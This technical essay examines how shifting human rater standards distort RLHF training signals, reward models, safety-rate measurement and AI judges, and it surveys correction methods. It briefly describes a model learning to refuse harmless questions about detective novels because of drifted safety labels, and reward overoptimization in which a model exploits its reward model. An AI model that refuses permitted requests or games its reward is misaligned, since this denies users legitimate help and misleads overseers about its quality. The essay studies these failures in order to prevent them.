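Suppose raters take the same amount c off every answer to a prompt, so that an answer of quality q(a) gets a rating of q(a) − c. Training changes the model to raise its average rating. The direction of that change, called the policy gradient, is

Σ ∇π(a) × (q(a) − c) = Σ ∇π(a) × q(a) − c × Σ ∇π(a)

The sum runs over all the answers the model could give. Their probabilities always add up to 1, so making some answers more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. The last sum is therefore zero, and c drops out.

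Imagine that a model writes a personal toast of quality 5 half the time and a generic one of quality 3 the other half. A small push toward the personal toast raises its probability by 0.25 per unit and lowers the other's by the same amount, so the gradient is

0.25 × 5 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.5

If raters become a full point stricter, it is 0.25 × 4 − 0.25 × 2, which is still 0.5.

The number c is called a baseline, and it can differ from prompt to prompt. Raters can therefore be much stricter about medical questions than about toasts without changing the expected gradient, as long as they are equally strict about every answer to the same question.

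A baseline does change how noisy training is. The model learns from a sample of answers, and COACH's rule would change the parameter by +2.5 after a personal toast rated 5 and by −1.5 after a generic one rated 3. These updates average 0.5, but they differ in size and direction. If raters subtract 4 points, so that the personal toast gets +1 and the generic one gets −1, both updates are exactly 0.5. The rating minus the average quality is the advantage, so a rater whose standard rises along with the model is, in effect, reducing the noise. Most reinforcement learning methods already subtract an estimate of the usual reward, so a team using one of them gains little when raters do it too.

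A stricter standard is more useful when scores reach the top of the scale. Suppose the scale stops at 7, and the model now writes two toasts that would deserve 7.2 and 8.0 by the original standard. Raters who kept that standard would give both toasts a 7, so the model couldn't learn from the difference between them. Raters who became 2 points stricter would give them 5.2 and 6.0 on average.

A team that trains on comparisons doesn't need raters' standards to rise. If both toasts in a comparison come from the current model, each has to beat something the model can already do. Once the model writes only good toasts, a good toast wins only about half its comparisons, however strict the raters are.

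### When strictness does change what the model learns

The baseline argument fails if the amount c depends on the answer. In the toast example, suppose raters have grown tired of personal anecdotes and take 2.5 points off the personal toast but nothing off the generic one. The gradient becomes

0.25 × 2.5 − 0.25 × 3 = −0.125

and the model learns to write the worse toast.

The same happens when raters get stricter about one quality, such as style, and switching to comparisons doesn't help.

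Raters' reactions to a particular style can also make a model switch back and forth between styles. Suppose a model writes toasts using two equally good opening lines, and raters give lower scores to whichever one they see most often. At first the model uses "Good evening, everyone" 90% of the time. It switches to "What a beautiful day" after the next round of training, and switches back in the round after that. If each round changes the model only a little, it may instead settle on using both about equally, which users would probably like. A team should find out whether raters object to the line itself or to reading it forty times a day, since most users will hear only one toast.

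The argument also fails when stored scores from different rounds are combined. Within a round, every answer to a prompt loses the same c. But if raters became a point stricter between March and May, and a reward model is trained on both months' scores, May's answers lose a point and March's lose nothing. The reward model then overrates whatever was typical of the March answers, including their flaws.

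One remedy is to compare only scores that a person gave at about the same time. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) did this with scores from 50 people, who had rated game-playing agents continuously for five to ten minutes per game. They assumed that a person's standard barely moves within five seconds. They compared every pair of scores within each run of ten consecutive scores, treated differences under 5% of the scale as ties, and otherwise labeled the higher-scored behavior as better. When the person's feedback was good, a reward model trained on these pairs worked better than one trained on the raw scores. When Ji and Chen combined the reward models of many people, the method also worked well with less reliable feedback.

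The evidence in *Pref-GUIDE* that standards had drifted is weaker. The paper's plots show that similar behavior got very different scores, but they don't separate early scores from late ones, so ordinary inconsistency would produce the same plots. The paper therefore supports using local comparisons but doesn't show exactly what problem they solved.

A rise in strictness that is the same for every reply can also do harm when training adds up the ratings in a conversation, because the model controls how many replies there are. Suppose the team subtracts 4 from each rating, so a reply rated 4.5 gets a reward of +0.5. Ten such replies total +5, so training favors longer conversations. If raters become one point stricter, each reply gets −0.5 and ten total −5. The model now does better by ending the conversation early, even though nobody wanted shorter conversations.

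MacGlashan and colleagues saw a related failure in their simulations. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximizes the sum of its rewards, got +1 for every correct step. It performed badly because it learned to avoid the goal, where the rewards would stop.

Something similar may explain why an agent's scores in Atari games fell by up to 98% when Ramesh and colleagues simulated trainers who underrated it according to its past performance. A learner that estimates its usual reward from past experience may struggle when the reward keeps falling, so a team shouldn't assume that its training method will remove a steady decline as completely as the formula does.

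### The cost to measurement

Even if rising standards help training, they make progress hard to see. In the table of three kinds of toast, the average quality rose from 2.4 to 5.6. But the average advantage of the toasts the model wrote was zero at every stage, because an answer's advantage is its quality minus the average at that stage. If raters gave perfect advantage feedback, every version of the model would get the same mean score, so the ratings that work best for training could not be used to measure progress.

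Release thresholds have a similar problem. Suppose a company will release a model only if raters mark fewer than 2% of its answers as harmful. If raters become more lenient, as regular corrections might make them, a model that failed before can pass without having changed. Agreement between raters won't reveal the shift if they all become more lenient together.

Raters who become stricter may start to mark harmless answers as harmful once harmful ones are rare. This is an inference from the experiments, which used faces and research proposals, not chatbot answers.

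Suppose that in the first round, 10% of a model's answers are plainly harmful and another 20% are harmless but borderline, such as an explanation of how poisoners in detective novels avoid getting caught. Raters mark as harmful all the harmful answers and a tenth of the borderline ones, which is 12% of all answers. By the fifth round, only 1% of answers are harmful, but raters now mark 45% of the borderline ones as harmful.

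| | Truly harmful | Borderline answers marked harmful | Total marked harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| Round 5 | 1% | 9% | 10% |

The model has become ten times safer, but the measured rate has barely changed. If the team trains on these labels, 90% of the answers it penalizes in round 5 will be harmless, and the model may learn to refuse questions about detective novels.

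When a team pays people to provoke harmful answers, its raters' standards may rise less, because the raters still often read clearly harmful answers. The team could tell whether raters have become stricter by comparing their scores over time on borderline answers among its anchor items.

### Which standards should move

Levari and colleagues, who ran the dot experiments, argue that some concepts should depend on what else is around and others shouldn't. When yellow bananas are scarce, a shopper can reasonably count a speckled one as ripe. But a radiologist who sees few tumors shouldn't start calling healthy tissue a tumor.

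For a chatbot, the standard for "a good toast" is more like the standard for "ripe" and can reasonably change, because what counts as good depends on what else people could get. A toast that impressed people in March may be ordinary by May. The standard for "recommends more than the maximum dose" is more like the one for "tumor" and should stay fixed, because an overdose is equally dangerous however well the model answers other questions.

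Many rating forms combine a standard that should change with one that should stay fixed. When a single question asks "How good is this answer, considering helpfulness and safety?", a shift in the standard that should change can also shift the other. A team should ask about them separately.

Companies sometimes have good reasons to tighten a safety limit, for example after learning that people misuse a kind of answer that had seemed harmless. The team should then rewrite the raters' instructions on a known date and have raters judge a sample of old answers again under the new rule. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a rise in answers rated harmful comes from the model or the rule.

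If a safety standard has moved by accident, the team needs to have the borderline answers judged again by raters who apply the original limit correctly to the anchor items. This is because the team can't correct a yes-or-no judgment by adding a fixed amount, the way it can add 1.0 back to a score out of 7.

| Use of the ratings | Correct a risen standard? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal in the current round | No, if raters are equally strict about every answer to a prompt. Yes, if they have turned against one quality or style, or if training adds up several ratings per conversation. | Have the same rater judge all the answers to a prompt in one sitting. Use fixed pairs to check whether preferences have changed. |
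| Stored training data | Yes, before combining scores from different rounds. Comparisons made in one sitting can stay as they are unless raters' priorities have changed. | Save the rater, date and instructions with every score. Use differences within a round where possible. |
| Progress tracking | Yes, always. | Correct the scores with anchor items, or compare the new version directly with an old one. |
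| Safety limit | Yes, and have doubtful labels judged again. | Ask specific questions, repeat the same borderline answers every round, and change the limit only in writing. |

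## Training a reward model on ratings whose standard has moved

Ratings are expensive, so a team usually adds each new batch to its existing ones and trains the next reward model on all of them. If raters became stricter along the way, the same score reflects a different standard in different batches. A toast that earned a 4 in May may be better than one that earned a 5 in March, but training on the raw scores teaches the reward model to rate the March toast higher.

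Statisticians have models that correct for shifts in raters' standards, but they built most of them for exams and other settings where people score people. The evidence from language-model training comes from one company's records and two studies that simulated changing or unchanging raters. None of these sources measured whether real raters' standards had moved.

### A better answer with a lower score

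By round 3 of the invented example, raters were one point stricter than in round 1. Suppose they scored a toast of quality 4.6 at 4.6 in round 1, and a better toast, of quality 5.2, at 4.2 in round 3. A reward model that fits both scores ranks the worse toast higher, and training on its rewards then pushes the language model toward toasts like the worse one.

Reversals like this would be common. Average quality was 4.0 in round 1 and 5.4 in round 3. If answers vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.8, a random answer from round 3 is better than a random answer from round 1 about 89% of the time, but it gets the higher score only about 64% of the time, even if raters make no mistakes.

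A reward model also has to score answers it has never seen, so it learns which features go with high or low scores in its training data. Suppose the round 3 model ends 90% of its toasts by offering to write a shorter version, the round 1 model did so 10% of the time, and raters don't care either way. Among toasts of a quality that both rounds produced equally often, 90% of those with the offer come from round 3, when raters scored the same quality one point lower. Toasts with the offer therefore lose 0.9 points on average, and those without it lose 0.1. The reward model learns to take off 0.8 points for the offer, and the next language model learns not to make it.

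Users might not miss the offer, but the reward model would also penalize anything else that newer answers do more often, such as checking a date before stating it.

The team's usual test, checking how well the reward model predicts held-out scores from the pool, won't reveal the problem. Those scores contain the same drift, so the false penalty makes the predictions more accurate.

### When raters' priorities change

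Pooling comparisons does less damage, because a uniform rise in strictness cancels within each pair, but changes in raters' priorities still affect the results. In the earlier example of an accurate but clumsy answer and a well-written one with mistakes, raters picked the well-written answer 62% of the time when they weighted accuracy and style equally, and 27% when accuracy had a weight of 0.8.

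A reward model trained on equal numbers of both judgments fits their average, 45%, which puts the accurate answer ahead by 0.22. Early raters put it behind by 0.5 and later raters put it ahead by 1.0, so the reward model's preference matches neither group's. If the team bought three times as many comparisons in the later period as in the early one, the accurate answer's lead would be 0.59, so the reward depends partly on how the team spread its budget over the months.

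An answer that is better in both accuracy and style wins under either set of weights, so pooling can't reverse that preference. Pooling can reverse a preference only when one answer is more accurate and the other has better style. If the gaps in accuracy and style between paired answers are independent and about equally large, moving the weight on accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 changes which answer is better in about 17% of pairs.

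### Errors that raters share

A large pool of raters doesn't protect a reward model from a change that affects many of them in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show why with a short calculation. Suppose raters would normally pick answer A with probability p₀, and a fraction f of the labels come from raters in a changed state, who pick it with probability p₀ + δ. The pooled probability is

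(1 − f) × p₀ + f × (p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ

The result doesn't depend on the number of raters. In one of their illustrations, 20% of labels come from the changed state and the change is 15 percentage points, so a pair that should split 50–50 splits 53–47. With 10,000 independent labels, the standard error is half a percentage point, and the reward model learns the 3-point bias quite precisely.

Random mistakes, such as misclicks, instead move raters' choices toward 50–50. This shrinks the estimated gaps between answers, but on average the better answer still scores higher.

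Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also consider raters who work for the same vendor on the same schedule and so tend to err together. If n raters share conditions and the correlation between their judgments is ρ, their labels contain as much information as independent labels from a group smaller by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)ρ

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters are worth about 48 independent ones. If the team ignores this correlation, its error bars will be about 4.6 times too narrow, and a chance result can look like a firm finding. The correlation doesn't increase the bias.

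Training the language model can enlarge the error. A shift from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the gap in reward. In the ideal solution to the training problem, the odds of writing the favored answer instead of the other are multiplied by

e^(0.12 / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model. With λ at 1, the odds rise by 13%. With λ at 0.1, they more than triple.

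These figures are all illustrative, because nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters or the size of the effect in a real system. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also say that their hypothesis about stressed raters would be weakened if, for example, preferences held steady over time after controlling for topic, model version and instructions. The arithmetic still applies to any shift that raters share, and f could be close to 1 if they all read output from the same improving model.

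Keeping only the pairs that raters agree on won't remove errors they share. It may not help much with ordinary noise either. Nie and colleagues at Meta had three annotators judge each comparison and trained reward models on different versions of the data. On test pairs where all three annotators agreed, the model trained only on unanimous pairs scored 70.9%, while the model trained on a randomly chosen annotator's label for each pair scored 71.0%.

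### One offset per round

The simplest repair is to let the reward model's training account for a shift in each round:

score = r(prompt, answer) − cₜ + noise

Here r is the reward model's output, t is the round, and cₜ is how much stricter raters are than they were in round 1, so c₁ is 0. Training adjusts the reward model and the offsets cₜ together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones, and then the team keeps r and discards the offsets. With c₃ at 1.0, a score of 4.2 from round 3 counts as evidence that the toast's quality is 5.2, which puts the two toasts back in the right order.

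The offset is correct only if every rater's standard shifts by the same amount on every answer. If raters have become stricter only about long-winded answers, the offset spreads that change over all answers, and the reward model still gets contradictory scores for long-winded ones.

Subtracting each round's average score before pooling works only if the model's quality stayed the same. In the example, subtraction removes the model's 1.4-point improvement along with the 1.0-point drift. The observed averages were 4.0 in round 1 and 4.4 in round 3, so the round 1 toast of quality 4.6 becomes +0.6 and the round 3 toast of quality 5.2 becomes −0.2. The better toast was 0.4 points behind in the raw scores and is now 0.8 behind.

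Subtracting within a prompt is safer. If one rater scored two answers to the same prompt in one sitting, the team can train the reward model to match the difference between the scores:

penalty = [(score_A − score_B) − (r_A − r_B)]²

The offset cancels, so the team doesn't have to estimate it. But the data no longer links a toast from March directly to one from May, so the reward model has to infer their order from the features they share with other answers.

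### Telling a stricter rater from a better model

A large number of ratings isn't enough to estimate an offset, because adding 1 to both c₃ and the reward of every round 3 answer leaves the predicted scores unchanged. A reward model can often shift the rewards of one round's answers in this way, because each version of a language model writes in a recognizable way. An offset of 1.0 with an average quality of 5.4 therefore fits the round 3 scores as well as an offset of 0 with an average quality of 4.4.

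The same ratings can fit different combinations of rewards and offsets, where an offset is the shift in raters' standards between rounds. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and solving it requires something that stays fixed between rounds. Anchor items, which are the same answers rated again in later rounds, meet this requirement. The reward model gives an unchanged answer the same reward in every round, so any change in its score must come from the offset. Raters whose standards stayed the same can also link the rounds.

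A team that didn't include anchors can still repair its data. It can have today's raters score a random sample of round 1 answers mixed with new ones. The average change from the original scores estimates today's offset from round 1. A second sample, from round 2, shows how far the standard has moved since that round. The samples have to be random, because picking answers by their old scores would create apparent drift even if the standard hadn't moved.

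Without anchors or stable raters, the reward model can partly estimate the offset between rounds from features that vary within each round. Suppose that in both rounds, each factual error lowers an answer's score by 0.6 points relative to others in the same round. If answers average three errors in round 1 and one in round 3, greater accuracy alone should have raised the average score by 1.2 points. It rose by only 0.4, so the offset appears to be 0.8 points.

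In the example, the true offset is 1.0 and quality rose by 1.4. The method's estimates of both are 0.2 too low, possibly because of something the round 3 answers have in common, such as a warmer tone. Every round 3 answer has it and no round 1 answer does, so the scores can't be used to estimate how much raters value it. The method understates both the drift and the progress whenever the model improves in a way that all its answers share.

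### A separate severity for every rater

A single offset per round is wrong for a rater who moved more or less than average. The many-facet Rasch model from exam research gives each rater a severity of her own. A team can put the reward model in the place where exam researchers put the quality of an essay:

log [P(score of k) / P(score of k − 1)] = r − ρⱼₜ − τₖ

The severity of rater j in round t is ρⱼₜ, and τₖ is how hard it is to get from a score of k − 1 to k. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits a model of this form to scores for summaries, but gives each rater one severity for the whole dataset. It also adds a term for each dimension, since high scores may be harder to earn on some dimensions than on others. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) also applies rater models from exam research to people's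 judgments of AI output, to separate the quality of the output from the raters' severity.

*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) already combined this kind of model with deep learning, using comments rated on several questions. It points out that two raters of very different severity should give the same comment different ratings, so low agreement between them isn't a fault. But the method requires each rater to be consistent with herself. Standard drift breaks that requirement, which is why the formula above has a severity for each round.

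That seems to ask for too many estimates. With 36 raters and 10 rounds there are 360 severities, and ten anchors per rater are too few to measure each one well. The team can do much better by splitting severity into two parts:

ρⱼₜ = cₜ + dⱼₜ

The common part, cₜ, is the average severity in the round, and changes in it can be measured only with the anchors. The personal part, dⱼₜ, is how much stricter a rater is than her colleagues in the same round, and all the new answers help to estimate it. If 36 raters share a round of 5,000 ratings equally, each scores about 139 answers. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.8 and rater noise has a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error of each rater's average is 0.12, so a rater whose average is half a point below everyone else's is probably stricter.

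This works only if the team assigns answers to raters at random. If one rater gets all the medical questions and the model is bad at medicine, her average may be low because the answers are bad, not because she is severe.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that the Rasch tradition requires data to fit the model, whereas other statisticians usually change the model to fit the data. For a team with drifting raters, a bad fit is a useful warning. A rater who has become stricter about style and more lenient about facts has no single severity, so the formula will predict her scores badly whatever value the team gives ρ.

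The basic model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) calls this assumption potentially unrealistic. Generalized versions of the model multiply the right-hand side by a factor φ that is larger for raters who separate good answers from bad ones more sharply. This factor plays the same role as k, which describes how decisive raters are in comparisons.

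Mignemi and colleagues add two effects of rating order. A rater's bias toward an item can depend on the quality of the item she rated just before, and her φ can change smoothly over the sequence as she learns or gets tired. They tried the model in simulations, on ratings of smells whose order was recorded, and on an assessment of health-care professionals. The model is designed for changes within a sequence of ratings and doesn't replace the offset between rounds. To use it, a chatbot team would need to save the order in which each rater saw the answers.

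### Severity as a random walk

A team can also build in exam researchers' assumption that a rater's severity stays close to what it was in the previous period. It treats severity as a random walk, in which each month's value is the previous one plus a small random step, and adds a penalty for every change:

(ρₜ − ρₜ₋₁)² / (2σ²)

where σ is the typical size of a step. In exam marking, this assumption has improved estimates of how severe raters were in each period.

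It can't replace anchors, though. We can see this by applying the penalty, with σ at 0.2, to the three histories that fitted the observed averages of 4.0, 4.3 and 4.4 equally well.

| What happened | Offsets in the three rounds | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Model keeps improving, raters get stricter | 0, 0.5, 1.0 | 6.25 |
| Model slows down, raters stay the same | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Model does not improve, raters get more lenient | 0, −0.3, −0.4 | 1.25 |

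The penalty selects the history without drift, even if the raters' standards did drift. A team that fits this model without anchors will get a smooth curve of rater severity that mostly reflects the team's starting assumption.

### Raters whose accuracy changes

Some judgments have a right answer, such as whether a toast exceeds the requested length. For these, the relevant measure is each rater's accuracy, which can also change over time.

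Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010), in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, estimate each annotator's current accuracy and use it to decide whom to ask next. Their method is a variant of the particle filter, which keeps many guesses about an unknown quantity, shifts each one slightly over time, and gives more weight to those that make the latest data likely.

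A team that knows each rater's accuracy can combine their votes better. If a rater is right with probability a, her vote should count for log[a / (1 − a)]. Suppose a rater who is 80% accurate says that a toast is too long and two who are 60% accurate say it isn't. Her vote counts for 1.39 and theirs for 0.41 each, so there is a 64% probability that the toast is too long. If her accuracy has since fallen to 60%, the other two should outvote her.

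In experiments, the method significantly outperformed asking every annotator about every example and taking the majority vote. It also tracked annotators' true accuracy quite well without known answers.

That last result appeals to teams with no answer key, but it won't hold when raters drift together. Without known answers, the main evidence about a rater is whether the others agree with her. If most raters gradually widen their idea of "unsafe" and one keeps to the original definition, this kind of method will rate her as less accurate and give her vote less weight.

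### Counting old comparisons for less

A team can also leave the old labels as they are and give them less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this for direct preference optimization (DPO). The same weighting works for a reward model:

penalty for a pair from time t = −γ^(T − t − 1) × log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest comparisons, from time T − 1, have a weight of 1, and each step further back multiplies the weight by γ. With γ at 0.95, a comparison's weight falls to about half after 14 steps.

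The method works without information about how preferences changed, but it assumes that the total change is limited, every comparison has a date, and the current preferences are the right ones to train on. If raters drifted by accident, the last assumption is false, and the weighting makes the model adopt the drifted standard faster.

Son and colleagues tested the weighted method with a version of Llama 2 on comparisons whose labels they changed artificially. In one dataset, one automatic reward model supplied the labels up to a certain date and another supplied them afterwards. When the switch came late and nearly all the pairs had changed labels, the weighted method predicted the current preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary DPO. When the reward changed gradually from helpfulness to safety, the weighted method was more than 10 points more accurate.

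Writing the date into the prompt without changing the weights made no meaningful difference. In a smaller synthetic test, discarding all data outside a recent window reached about the same accuracy as down-weighting but took more training steps.

These simulated changes were much larger than a rating team is likely to see. In the dataset that switched between two reward models, the weighted method did no better than ordinary DPO when 70% or fewer of the pairs had changed labels. The hypothetical shift from equal weights to 80% accuracy, already a drastic one, would change about 17% of labels. The experiments therefore show that down-weighting can help when preferences reverse, but they give little reason to expect a gain under ordinary drift.

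Down-weighting is also a weak remedy for drifting scores. In the example of the toasts that offer a shorter version, giving round 1 scores a tenth of their normal weight lowers the false penalty only from 0.8 to about 0.46. An accurate offset removes the penalty and keeps all the data.

If preferences haven't moved, giving old comparisons less weight loses useful information. With γ at 0.95 and equal amounts of data from 100 time steps, the weighted data is about as informative as 39 unweighted steps. But Son and colleagues found that their method matched ordinary DPO when there was no drift, so the loss made no visible difference with their 10,000 training pairs.

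### Keeping old data or dropping it

The choice depends on how much data bears on the question and how far preferences have moved. Suppose two rounds each contain n comparisons that show how much raters value one feature, such as a joke in the first line. Between the rounds, its value changed by b in the reward. A team that uses only the new round gets an estimate with a squared error of about 4/n. Pooling both rounds halves the random part to 2/n but adds a bias of b/2, since half the data reflects the old value. Pooling is better when

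b < √(8 / n)

| Relevant comparisons per round | Largest shift at which pooling is still better |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 |

A team should keep old comparisons for rare kinds of prompt, where it has few judgments and noise is a bigger problem than the change in raters' standards. For very common prompts, the newest round of comparisons is the better guide if those standards have changed even slightly.

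When raters' preferences don't change, training the reward model on the ratings from every round works best. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied how to limit overoptimization, in which a language model learns to exploit errors in its reward model, so that its reward keeps rising while its answers get worse. Using small open models, they ran four rounds of collecting preferences, training a reward model and training the language model against it. In each round, the current model answered 1,000 prompts, and a much larger reward model, standing in for human raters, picked the better of two answers.

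One study compared three ways to train the next reward model: on all the comparisons so far, on only those from the latest round, or on a sample from every round with the total held constant. Using all of them worked best, as judged by a larger reward model, and the sample did slightly better than the latest round alone. A language model that had been through only one round collapsed when it was trained far from its starting point, and all three methods prevented this.

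Averaging the outputs or weights of the old reward models, instead of merging the old data, did about as well as using the latest reward model alone. With larger reward models, by the fourth round some ways of combining them did nearly as well as using all the data. Most methods improved less after the third round.

The larger reward model never changed, so a label from round 1 was still as valid in round 4. The only possible drawback of keeping old data in this experiment was the extra computing time. The benefit probably came mostly from having more data, since the constant-sized sample gained so little. The result is good evidence that a team shouldn't throw comparisons away just because they came from a weaker model, but it can't show whether to keep them after the team's raters have changed.

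The closest thing to a real test comes from work on Meta's social chat model. Nie and colleagues trained reward models on growing collections of comparisons and tested each on four batches from September to December 2024. When raters judged finished conversations, the reward models usually agreed with them on about 55% to 60% of pairs from later batches. When raters chatted with the model themselves, agreement was only 50% to 55%, as the table shows.

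| Reward model's training data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| Up to October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| Up to November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| Up to December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

A reward model did hardly better than chance on a batch it had never seen, so it had to keep training on new data. Adding the batch to its training raised accuracy by around 12 to 14 points, and accuracy on older batches stayed about the same or rose a little.

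Consistent guidelines may explain this, or the reward model may infer from the text roughly when a conversation took place and apply that period's preferences. It would then score well on every batch even if the raters' standards had changed. Each of these reward models trained on all the data up to its date, so the table also doesn't show whether the latest batch alone would have been enough.

The table can't separate drift from the effects of the newer models and new conversation topics in each batch, but a rough calculation suggests that these other changes probably explain most of the drop in accuracy. On finished conversations, the September reward model's accuracy fell from 72.5% on its own batch to 57.2% on October's. For drift alone to cause that drop, raters would have had to reverse about a third of their choices in less than a month, assuming they were equally likely to reverse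 the choices the reward model got right and the ones it got wrong. That would take a much bigger change in priorities than going from equal weights to putting 80% of the weight on accuracy.

Fresh data also helped at another stage. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model in two ways, on prompts from users of its latest version and on prompts from users of earlier versions. In a test on real users, active users engaged 10.6% more with the model trained on the fresh prompts. The difference was in the prompts, so this isn't evidence about old ratings, but it is a reason to keep collecting fresh data.

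Their results also showed that a high reward doesn't prove that a model is good. Their reward model preferred version 12's answers to the previous version's in 70.7% of user conversations but only 43.7% of internal test conversations, and active users engaged 2.9% less with version 12. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. A reward model that learned a false penalty from drift in raters' standards could produce the same pattern, so a team that sees it should check its old scores as well as its training settings.

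To find out how much of a drop in accuracy comes from its raters, a team can have current raters judge 1,000 of September's pairs again, chosen from those the September reward model didn't train on. The raters shouldn't see the old labels. The team then tests the September reward model on the new labels. If accuracy is still about 72%, the raters' priorities haven't changed and the old comparisons can stay in the pool. If it has dropped to 65%, a difference of more than three times its standard error, the team has to decide which priorities it wants before it trains on either set of labels.

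## Using an AI judge that does not change as the rater

A team can also use a frozen judge, which is an AI model that rates answers in every round with the same weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the same prompt. It won't become stricter over the months, as people may. It doesn't get tired, remember last month's toasts or leave the team. If it reads one toast at a time, it also can't compare that toast with better ones in the same batch.

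The drawback of a frozen AI judge is that its mistakes don't change either. A person who has read forty padded answers may start to mark them down, but a frozen judge that overrates padding will do so in every round, and a language model trained on its scores will learn to pad.

The studies of AI judges tested language models directly, unlike most of the evidence on drift in people. But in most of them the judges scored benchmark answers, essays or research papers, and none followed a chatbot team through months of collecting ratings.

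### What has to stay the same

A team that uses a judge through a company's service may not control its weights, because the company can replace the model while keeping its name. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared how successive versions of such models marked essays. Severity changed by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, or about two-thirds of a step on each of the five skills marked. Between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, it changed by 45 points in the opposite direction.

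The change can be much larger. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had two versions of Claude Opus review the same 24 papers, with a prompt saying that about 30% of submissions are accepted. Opus 4.6 gave accepting scores to 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 to 12%. Changing the prompt or software settings moved each model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points.

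A team can avoid this by downloading an open-weight model and keeping the files. If it has to rent a model, it should pick a dated version and send the judge the same few test items every day. In the essay study, this check revealed within hours that the provider had restricted access to one of the judges.

The prompt and the answer form have to stay the same too. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the same model gives systematically different scores when the answer form changes from a 1-to-5 rating to true or false. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, told a judge to "reserve 4 for flawless work" and to choose the lower score when unsure. The judge's helpfulness scores fell by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to 0.9 points on a 7-point scale.

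Sampling settings such as temperature control how randomly the model picks its words. Even at a temperature of 0, where it always picks the likeliest word, its verdicts can change between runs. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the test with the same version, the same prompt and a temperature of 0. The overall score moved by about one point, but the result (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the prompts. At a temperature of 1, judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) were consistent with themselves 86% of the time, and different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time.

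An AI judge's average scores are steadier than its single verdicts. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) scored the same outputs three times and found very little variation in the means. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, repeated its judgments ten times. The uncertainty in its averages was small compared with the spread across all models, but about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other. This noise matters little to a team tracking large changes, but it matters more for training labels because the reward model learns from single verdicts. Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random error.

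Finally, each judgment needs a fresh context that contains nothing from earlier judgments. *Judged in Company* (2026) reports that when several items share a context, the verdict on one depends on the others, which is the problem the team was trying to avoid. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), checking many criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, and the smaller judge marked more criteria as met. The context should also leave out old scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) showed judges a randomly chosen earlier score and concludes that such scores compromise their independence.

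### How large the biases are

A judge that repeats its verdicts can still be biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 AI judges. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 percentage points of that. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was off by 19 points, picking one of the two positions 69% of the time. Qwen's test-retest reliability was still above 0.95, so a team that checked only for consistency would have approved it.

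The usual remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of judgments and can turn many pairs into ties. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of older open-weight models and found that 55.4% of pairs changed winner when the order changed. Random noise can't explain that, because a judge that picks answer A with probability p in either order gives conflicting verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%.

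Studies disagree about whether AI judges favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (about 0.01 or less) between how much longer an answer was and whether the judge picked it. That is surprisingly low, since longer answers are often more complete and even an unbiased judge should pick them somewhat more often. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested length more directly by comparing answers with expanded versions of themselves. On a measure where 0 means no bias, three judges favored the expanded versions by 0.24 to 0.44, while Claude slightly disfavored them, at −0.12. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which rates spoken dialogue, the preference for longer responses was 17.3% for AI judges and 12.9% for people. The effect depends on the judge and the task, so a team has to measure it for the judge and task it uses.

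Judges also tend to favor text from their own family of models. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, no judge rated its own answers, but each gave its family's answers more support than outside judges gave the same answers. The difference averaged 6.7 percentage points and ranged from 3.4 to 8.4. If a judge picked one of two equally good answers 56.7% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula would give that answer a reward about 0.27 higher than the other's.

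A likely reason is familiarity. Judges assigned each token of their own family's text about twice the probability they assigned to tokens of other families' text. Accounting for this reduced the family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove that familiarity causes it. Hiding which model wrote an answer therefore does little. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that revealing the names reduced the judges' preference for their own answers by only about 8%.

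Some judges don't favor their own outputs. *UDA* (2025) measured self-preference from −38% to +90% across judges on one benchmark, and *Play Favorites* (2025) found almost none in some older Claude models and a negative self-preference in Llama 3 8B.

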